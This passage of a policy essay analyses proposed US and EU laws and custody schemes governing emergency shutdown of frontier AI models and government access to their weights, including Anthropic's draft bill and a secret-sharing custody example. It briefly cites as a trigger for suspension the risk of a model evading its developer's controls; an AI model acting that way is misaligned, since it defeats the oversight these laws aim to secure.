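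The developer would have to hand over the weights only if the secretary of energy asked for them and the testing required them. A developer could argue that hosted access was enough, but the bill sets up no procedure for deciding that dispute. It also puts no limit on how long the department could keep a copy or which other agencies could use it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill contains no instructions for what to do with the weights then.

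A developer with outside custodians could comply if the custodians had agreed in advance to release the weights to the department. Otherwise, the developer would break the law by failing to deliver the weights, and it could not lawfully deploy the model. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The richest developers could afford that minimum, but a court could impose more, and large customers would be reluctant to rely on an illegal product. This is the only bill that would effectively forbid a design that locks the government out.

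The testing program would also draft options, including "potential nationalization", for Congress to consider if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. So the program could give the executive branch a copy of the weights before Congress had decided whether the government should own any.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, could also affect the weights. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a new federal department that would inspect advanced models and approve them before release. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled. People who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could use forfeiture to take intellectual property and assets associated with a violation.

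The weights of a banned model would be an obvious thing to forfeit. The sponsors seem to want such models destroyed rather than used. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* quotes the proposal as having the new agency "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If a lock left officials with an encrypted file they could not open, they could still delete it, but they would have more trouble confirming that it was the right file and that nobody had another copy.

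Trained refusals would not exempt a model from the ban. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include a system that can "easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A developer that could remove the refusals with some further training would still have a prohibited system. The definition is also loose enough that a prosecutor might try to apply it to existing models, which would make forfeiture a concern much sooner than the bill's title suggests.

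| Proposal | Report | Admit evaluators | Shut down | Hand over the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No duty | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | No duty | No duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents, within 15 days | Inspectors can check compliance with an order | Must keep the ability and obey orders | Must preserve them after an order |
| FRONTIER Act | Incidents, within 72 hours | Private reviewers | Must obey orders | No duty |
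| American AI Security Act | Training, tests and release plans | The NSA, before release | The NSA's recommendations can hold up a release | Depends on the meaning of "access" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new department monitors development | The department, before release | Must obey orders | Possible forfeiture after a violation |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Technical details, on request | Department of Energy | No separate duty, but no release without compliance | Yes, on request |

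### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump can veto what they pass. To override him, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, so bills with sponsors from both parties have an advantage.

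The Kill Switch Act is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass it before the session ends, and House Democrats elected him caucus chair nine days later. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so his idea will probably return in January if the current bill fails.

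The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records no later action. Trahan is rewriting the bill to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill with her. She has published a summary of the changes but no new text, so the provisions on auditors and emergency orders could still change.

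Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, a week after the elections, and it is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, is also in committee. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the only proposal that expressly calls for weights, has made little visible progress. It has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action after that. However, a senator could copy its list of required materials into a more popular bill with a short amendment.

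### What Brussels can demand

The European Union's AI Act already gives regulators compulsory access to models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

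For an evaluation, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a hosted model. The article does not mention weights. A developer could argue that lawmakers would have named weights if they had meant to include them, as they did in Article 53's exemption for certain open-source models. The Commission could reply that "further appropriate technical means" is deliberately open-ended. Even if the Commission is right, the phrase is easier to read as allowing evaluators to examine the weights on the developer's machines than as entitling the Commission to keep a copy.

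Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, information or a required measure up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

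A developer with outside custodians could therefore sell its model in Europe as long as evaluators could test it and the developer could withdraw it. The Act places the duty on the developer, so it could not blame a custodian for shutting evaluators out. The Commission may use these powers only to enforce the Act and investigate systemic risks, so it could not use them to get a model for an army or a police force. The Act also does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a European government that wanted the weights for those purposes would have to rely on national law.

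### Lessons from wiretapping

Congress has previously regulated designs that could obstruct law enforcement. In the early 1990s, the FBI feared that new digital phone networks would make wiretaps impossible. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required phone companies to keep their networks able to carry out court-ordered interceptions. Like the Kill Switch Act, it requires companies to have an ability in advance and leaves them much of the choice about how to provide it.

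The 1994 law exempts a phone company from decrypting a customer's call unless the company supplied the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt the communication". A company may therefore supply encryption and keep no key. So Congress knowingly allowed a design that left companies unable to give the police a readable call.

The same exception does not fit model weights well, though developers would like it to cover them. A developer needs its weights to run the model, so it would usually possess what it needed to comply, unless its hardware actually prevented its own staff from copying the running model. The exception also concerns what customers say to each other, not a company's own secrets, such as its weights.

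In another respect, the 1994 law supports the developers' position. An interception on a phone company's premises requires a court order or other lawful authorization, and a company employee has to switch it on. A similar law for AI would require developers to answer lawful requests on their own machines, with an employee who could see each order. The 1994 law is not a precedent for handing over the weights, which would be closer to giving the police a copy of the phone network. The required access has also created a target for spies. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests.

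Under a 2024 amendment to the Investigatory Powers Act, British ministers can also require a communications company to notify them before it makes a change that would hinder lawful access. The notice does not itself let them veto the change. But if they separately order the company to maintain some capability and the company asks for a review of that order, it generally may not make changes that would weaken its ability to help until the review is over.

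A similar rule for AI would threaten a lock more than a demand for the weights would, because officials would learn of the lock before it took effect. They could then ask a court to stop the developer, or demand a copy of the weights while the developer could still provide one. The FRONTIER Act has a much weaker version, which would require a large developer to explain any significant change to its published safety framework within 30 days after making it. By then, the lock could already be in place.

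### Which designs are lawful

As of the start of December 2026, no federal statute prohibits a US developer from building any of the designs in the first table, although moving weights abroad could require an export license if the Commerce Department sends another letter. Even a network that nobody can switch off is not clearly illegal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that "no law guarantees" that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which they can do without a readable copy of the weights.

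The Kill Switch Act would forbid commercial frontier models that their developers could not stop, and probably those whose developers could not tell users apart. It would allow outside custodians and foreign storage. The FRONTIER Act would not ban any of the designs outright, but a developer that could not stop its model would risk enormous fines the first time the secretary of commerce ordered a suspension. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer could keep a lock only if the Department of Energy never asked for the weights or could get through the lock when it did.

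It is less clear what would happen to a lock built before any of these bills passed. The developer would have broken no law at the time, but it would still have to change the design or withdraw the model once the new duty applied. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials setting a penalty must consider a company's culpability and good-faith efforts. A developer could cite an off switch and access for evaluators as evidence of good faith, while one that had locked out everyone, including safety testers, would have much less evidence to offer.

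It is also unsettled whether a developer would be responsible for custodians who refused to cooperate. A regulator would suspect that the developer had chosen them because they would refuse, while the developer would reply that custodians who always agreed would be useless. The custodians' contracts could reduce the problem by requiring them to admit evaluators and preserve evidence, leaving them discretion only over whether to release a copy. The developer could then meet every duty in the first table except handing over the weights, which it could not do alone.

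## Can emergency access be shared so that no one holds it alone?

A custodian who may refuse to release a copy of the weights needs a rule for when to agree, and the public needs a reason to trust whoever chose the custodian. Several arrangements try to provide both without leaving the final decision to a chief executive or a president. Most of the detailed proposals were written for other purposes. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 is about stopping models, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, has written mainly about how agencies use AI and how governments should prepare to regulate it. Lawmakers could adapt these proposals to a release of weights, though some would fit badly. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

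| Arrangement | Who must agree | How fast | Who could abuse it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order on a stated standard | An official who applies and a judge | Hours to weeks | Officials who mislead a judge | The judge, or a developer that controls the evidence |
| Consent from Congress | The president and both chambers | Weeks to years | A party that controls both branches | Either chamber, and often a committee chair |
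| Testers inside the developer | The developer, unless a law obliges it | Hours to notice a danger, days to report it | Testers who leak secrets or secretly work for an agency | A developer that picks lenient testers |
| Split custody with public bodies | A set number of custodians | Hours to days | Anyone who can sway enough custodians | Enough custodians acting together |
| International custody | Officials of several countries | Days to months | A bloc of member governments | The host country, or any member with a veto |

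### A judge and a stated standard

Anthropic had been showing its draft bill to a few congressional offices when Politico published it on October 16. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other department, agency or officer could suspend its development, release or internal use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June policy framework, the basis for the draft, would cover only companies that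 train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

The department would have a hard case to make. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to argue in detail why the model was dangerous, separately from anything an outside evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge who had already found an imminent risk to more than 50 people would presumably consider that harm anyway. Calvin's more serious objection is that,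 as he reads the draft, the department must show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, which is difficult to prove about a model that few people outside the company have studied.

The draft also contains a 72-hour deadline, but it applies to the evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, periodically examine each developer and its models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. An evaluator who became suspicious on the first day of a three-week assessment could therefore wait 24 days to report and still meet the deadline. The department would then have to prepare its case, and the judge would have to hear it.

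Courts can move faster than that. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compares the draft to the laws on urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. A judge could issue one within hours, whereas Judge Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March.

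### Written by the company it would bind

Anthropic is one of the companies the bill would regulate, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticizes the company more harshly in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

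A regulated company wrote the bill, which is a reason to read it suspiciously but doesn't show which terms are bad. Mother Jones finds the harm threshold alarming because a model that might kill only a few people would escape it, but the threshold comes from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. The rules on evaluators look more like a favor to the industry. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could choose and pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If he is right, a developer could block an order without appearing in court, because the department might have no other source of information from inside the company. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

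Bullock also makes the best argument for the draft's weak enforcement powers. He notes that the draft gives the department much less power than the FRONTIER Act does to write rules and order emergency shutdowns. He argues that these powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit them. Anthropic had been through that kind of dispute, which explains why it would want a judge involved and why its critics think it is protecting itself.

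Making one federal court the only route is harder to defend. According to Hashim, the draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. If officials in Washington ignored a danger, perhaps because they were friendly with the developer, nobody else could step in. Eight states were already suing OpenAI to halt its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the leak, Cimino called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and Anthropic promised to rewrite it. Cimino wants states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut models down.

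The bar on other agencies might not have prevented either of Anthropic's disputes with the government. The June shutdown letter came from the Commerce Department, the one agency the draft exempts, and Cimino says the draft leaves export controls in place. In the February dispute, Hegseth wanted to use Claude, but the draft restricts only officials who want to suspend a model. The bar also wouldn't protect a developer from a demand for its weights.

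### Stop first, copy last

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz writes that officials should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. He argues that a mistake about frontier AI, unlike an ordinary workplace hazard, could be permanent. He points out that the government already took down Fable 5 this way, but it improvised and damaged relations with allies. He thinks a formal power that the developer could quickly challenge in court would be better.

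This rule is sensible for a shutdown, because a judge can reverse a mistaken one. The developer loses sales and its customers lose a service, but the model can be back within days. It would be a bad rule for access to the weights, because no later ruling could reliably undo the copying.

US surveillance law offers a model for the first half of such a rule. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve foreign intelligence surveillance immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally can't use what it learned as evidence. A shutdown law could copy this almost exactly, but a judge would have to approve any order for the weights before officials received anything. The surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, which would be dangerous here too. A judge deciding whether officials can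 have a copy of the weights should also hear from the developer, or from an independent lawyer with a security clearance if the evidence is secret.

The draft's harm threshold would be the wrong standard for releasing a copy of the weights. It fits a model that officials need to switch off, but a developer's bankruptcy, one of the few good reasons to transfer the weights to another custodian, puts nobody's life at imminent risk. A judge would instead need to ask whether a shutdown, an inspection or hosted access would be enough. The judge would also need to ask which agency would receive the copy and for what purpose, when the agency would have to delete it, and who would check.

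### Consent from Congress

A judge can check whether officials have met a standard, but somebody has to write the standard and decide how the government may use what it gets. O'Keefe, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, wants Congress to do more than pass general rules because AI systems could take over the work of whole departments. Congress already has a say in who runs a department through Senate confirmation. If an AI system did most of a department's work, the system's design would matter at least as much as who runs the department.

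Under his proposal, Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", areas in which the executive branch could not use AI without explicit permission. He suggests criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments inside the country. A president who wanted an exception would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its users and the changes officials could make to it. Congress could amend the president's proposal and vote on it as an ordinary bill. It could make the permission expire on a set date, or void it if officials broke the conditions. Officials who willfully violated the ban, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

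The proposal covers what agencies do with AI, regardless of who holds the weights. An agency could lawfully hold a copy for defending networks and still commit a crime by using it to choose which protesters to prosecute. Helping with a prohibited use would also be a crime, so developers would gain a legal reason to refuse some demands. But O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without asking Congress, because they need a prototype to show Congress. An agency that held the weights for testing could secretly use them in its operations, and the prosecutors who enforce the penalties answer to the president. Congress could close this gap by allowing tests only through hosted access, or by having its own staff inspect the test site.

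The obvious problem with O'Keefe's proposal is Congress, which he describes as unpopular and paralyzed by gridlock. He answers that lawmakers are capable of detailed work, since early Congresses decided military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. They would need expert help, so he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, a shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers on which members could try out a proposed system. The office would give each party advice it trusted and let Congress judge the executive's proposals without relying on the executive's experts.

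The new Congress has not yet agreed on who should handle AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on the subject to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Crowell & Moring expects interest from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

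Even a well-run legislature would be too slow to approve each emergency transfer. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, which was very fast for a major law. Letting a handful of congressional leaders approve a transfer by telephone would be quicker but probably unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber could not overturn an executive decision alone, because Congress has to act through bills that pass both chambers and go to the president. O'Keefe's design avoids this problem by using one statute for the ban and another for each exception. For emergencies, Congress would have to define in advance when officials may ask for the weights and let a judge apply the definition. It could also make the permission lapse after, say, 60 days unless both chambers renewed it, but an agency that kept a secret copy would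 still have the model.

### Preparing without deciding

A judge or senator who first hears about a model during an emergency will tend either to believe whoever seems most expert or to wait too long. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding strict regulation for now while spending heavily on the government's ability to regulate later. They want strong institutions, flexible legal authorities and good information in place before anyone knows which dangers will appear.

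Winter and Bullock begin from the possibility that AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody can say what the main risks will be, and governments have a poor record of guessing. Congress passed a detailed law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Rules are also hard to change once a government commits to them. But hiring experts, building secure test sites and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence will have to improvise. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money spent on a given measure for a 5 percent chance that it helped.

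Their reasoning counts against both a permanent lock and a routine transfer of the weights, because each is hard to undo. A sealed copy that nobody can open until a court has ruled and several custodians have agreed leaves the choice open for longer. The copy has drawbacks even if nobody ever opens it, including the risk of theft.

Flexible authorities also make abuse easier. Winter and Bullock want an official to be able to respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but an official with that much discretion can also use it against a disfavored company. Bullock acknowledges this danger in an October comment on shutdown powers. A government can build its staff, test sites and knowledge without increasing anyone's power to seize a model, so it makes sense to build those first.

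### People already inside

Some of that knowledge could come from testers based permanently at the developer. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack reached OpenAI only after the damage was done, but a permanent tester could have seen the first alerts as they arrived. Seeing them would not guarantee a better decision, because OpenAI's own staff saw the first alert and let the test continue. But a tester whose salary did not depend on finishing the test might have judged it differently.

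Anthropic's draft moves partly in this direction. According to Bullock, it specifies that auditors work continuously, and it gives them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act does. He expects more ambitious bills on embedded auditors in the coming months. An embedded tester can be independent of the developer only if somebody else appoints and pays the tester. The US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to other plants after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

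Embedded testers make some emergency transfers unnecessary. If testers can examine the model, read the logs and call a regulator the same afternoon, officials have less need of their own copy to find out what is happening. Testers don't need the power to release the weights or stop the model, as long as they can warn someone who has it. An abusive government could recruit a tester as a spy, so a developer should let testers use the model on its own machines but not let them take anything away.

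In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees outside testers as one part of a wider effort to keep the security agencies from gaining sole control of AI. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism". States have always taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and he expects them to do the same with AI because the dangers are real. AI is also easier to control than printing or encryption was, since it depends on huge data centers and on investors who need the government's goodwill. He therefore asks how to spread the power the government will have, rather than trying to stop it from getting involved.

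To share emergency access more widely, Leicht wants civilian agencies to keep a role, because intelligence agencies classify what they learn and can then argue that only they know enough to decide. The NSA already chooses the models for the voluntary government preview, and it could hold one up without a formal veto. Leicht imagines officials slowing down the tests and calling the company back on Monday instead of Friday. He also wants Congress to pass a law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act, even if a later law would be better, because Congress may react to a crisis by giving the executive more power, as it did with the Patriot Act.

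The third share would go to people outside the government. If outside evaluators were better at testing models than the NSA, the agency could no longer claim to be the only competent judge. Leicht also points to the National Transportation Safety Board as a model, because it investigates crashes and can demand evidence but cannot regulate airlines. An investigator with those powers could tell the public what had happened at a developer without gaining control over its models.

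He admits that none of this would withstand a government determined to take control. His case depends on many officials not wanting the job. Good evaluators will satisfy an agency that wants them because it lacks expertise, but an agency that wants the weights in order to read people's messages will hardly care how well somebody else tests models. Split custody is meant to physically prevent a seizure, whereas spreading knowledge only makes one harder to justify.

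### Five custodians

Suppose a developer encrypts a stored copy of its weights and divides the key among five custodians: itself, an officer of a federal court, the research office that O'Keefe wants Congress to create, a state government and a university. Secret sharing, a technique the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets any three of them recover the key, while any two learn nothing about it. The key is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two custodians cannot work out the key. (Real systems use whole numbers and modular arithmetic, so the number of possible keys is finite but enormous.) To require four custodians, the developer would use a curve that takes four points to determine. Like any split custody,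 this protects only the stored copy.

The right number depends on how the custodians behave. Suppose each yields to an unlawful order with probability 0.3 and agrees to a lawful one with probability 0.9, and that each decides independently. These numbers are invented. If three must agree, abuse succeeds when three, four or all five yield:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which custodians yield. The same formula with 0.9 and 0.1 gives the chance that a lawful request succeeds. The last column of the table adds a 20 percent chance that a single threat sways all five custodians.

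| Custodians who must agree | Lawful request succeeds | Abuse succeeds, independent custodians | Abuse succeeds, with a shared threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 3.1% | 22.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.2% | 20.2% |

A single custodian would give in to 30 percent of unlawful orders and refuse 10 percent of lawful ones. If custodians decide independently, requiring three of five to agree would lower both rates. Requiring four would let through 3.1 percent of unlawful orders and more than 90 percent of lawful ones. Requiring all five would block nearly all unlawful orders, but any one custodian could also block a lawful one, so about 40 percent of lawful orders would fail.

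Because every custodian yields when the shared threat occurs, abuse can't fall below 20 percent no matter how many must agree. Requiring all five custodians to agree instead of four reduces abuse by only about two percentage points and raises the failure rate of lawful requests from about 8 percent to 41 percent. Adding custodians doesn't help much either. If nine custodians were independent and six had to agree, they would allow only 2.5 percent of abuses and 99.2 percent of lawful requests, which is better than any arrangement of five. With the shared threat, 22 percent of abuses would still succeed. Halving the chance of the threat to 10 percent would help far more, reducing abuse under the four-of-five rule from 22.5 to 12.8 percent.

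The shared threat raises each custodian's chance of yielding from 30 to 44 percent, but it would make abuse more likely even without that increase. Suppose each custodian's overall chance of yielding stayed at 30 percent, with 20 points of it coming from the shared threat. Under the four-of-five rule, abuse would still succeed about 20 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent if the custodians were independent, because the threat would cause them to yield together.

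A president could threaten all five custodians at once if he controls the grants, contracts and prosecutors they worry about. If he can dismiss the heads of two federal agencies that serve as custodians, those agencies are close to being one custodian with two votes. Officials could also invent secret evidence of an attack and show it to every custodian, in which case honest custodians may all agree to release the weights. To be independent, custodians therefore need different sources of information as well as different employers. The court's officer could have a technical adviser, the office in Congress could have staff from both parties, and at least one custodian could hear directly from the testers inside the developer.

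The public bodies in this example differ in ways that help guard against abuse. Federal judges have life tenure, state voters elect their own governments, and the minority party's staff in Congress has a strong incentive to expose an abuse. But a university may depend on federal research money, and a state may need federal help after a flood. A law creating the arrangement could give custodians fixed terms, guarantee their funding and forbid any official from appointing more than one of them.

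The abuse figures also cover only a single attempt. Under the three-of-five rule, an official who tried once a year for three years would have a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. One success would be enough, because nobody can reliably take back a released copy. Custodians should announce each failed attempt unless a judge orders secrecy, so that the next one meets more resistance.

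### Custody across borders

A custodian in another country is harder for a president to threaten than one at home. A developer might keep the encrypted file in the United States and give parts of the key to officials in Canada, Britain and Japan. This could avoid some of the export problems of moving the weights themselves, and it would give a say to a few of the countries whose users lost Fable 5 in June without being consulted.

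But allied governments share a weakness too, since they all depend on American military protection and many also depend on American chips. A president who threatened to withdraw both might sway them together. The allies could also take the weights for themselves if three foreign custodians were enough to open the file. Requiring at least two American and two foreign custodians to agree would prevent that, but it would also let either side block the other. Officials on call could answer within hours if a treaty had already settled the criteria, but an answer could take months if each government had to consult its parliament.

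Nuclear energy has a working example of international custody. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal fuel supply fails. Kazakhstan hosts the uranium but does not own it, and the agency releases it under criteria that member states approved in advance. Model weights would be harder to manage this way because, unlike uranium, they are not used up, so a country that received them once would never need to ask again.

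A more ambitious approach is to develop the most advanced AI jointly from the start. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members banning such work everywhere else. Member governments would then share control of the original weights, and no private developer would have weights that it could refuse to hand over. But whoever ran the consortium's laboratory would have better AI than everyone outside it, so the members would need strong checks on one another.

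The United States proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country could have vetoed its punishments. The Americans would have given up their own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. American officials would be in a similar position today, since most of the leading developers are in their country. They would have to let foreign governments block access to American models, possibly during a war those governments opposed. A treaty could exempt wartime requests, but its members would then have to agree on what counts as a war and who decides that one has begun.
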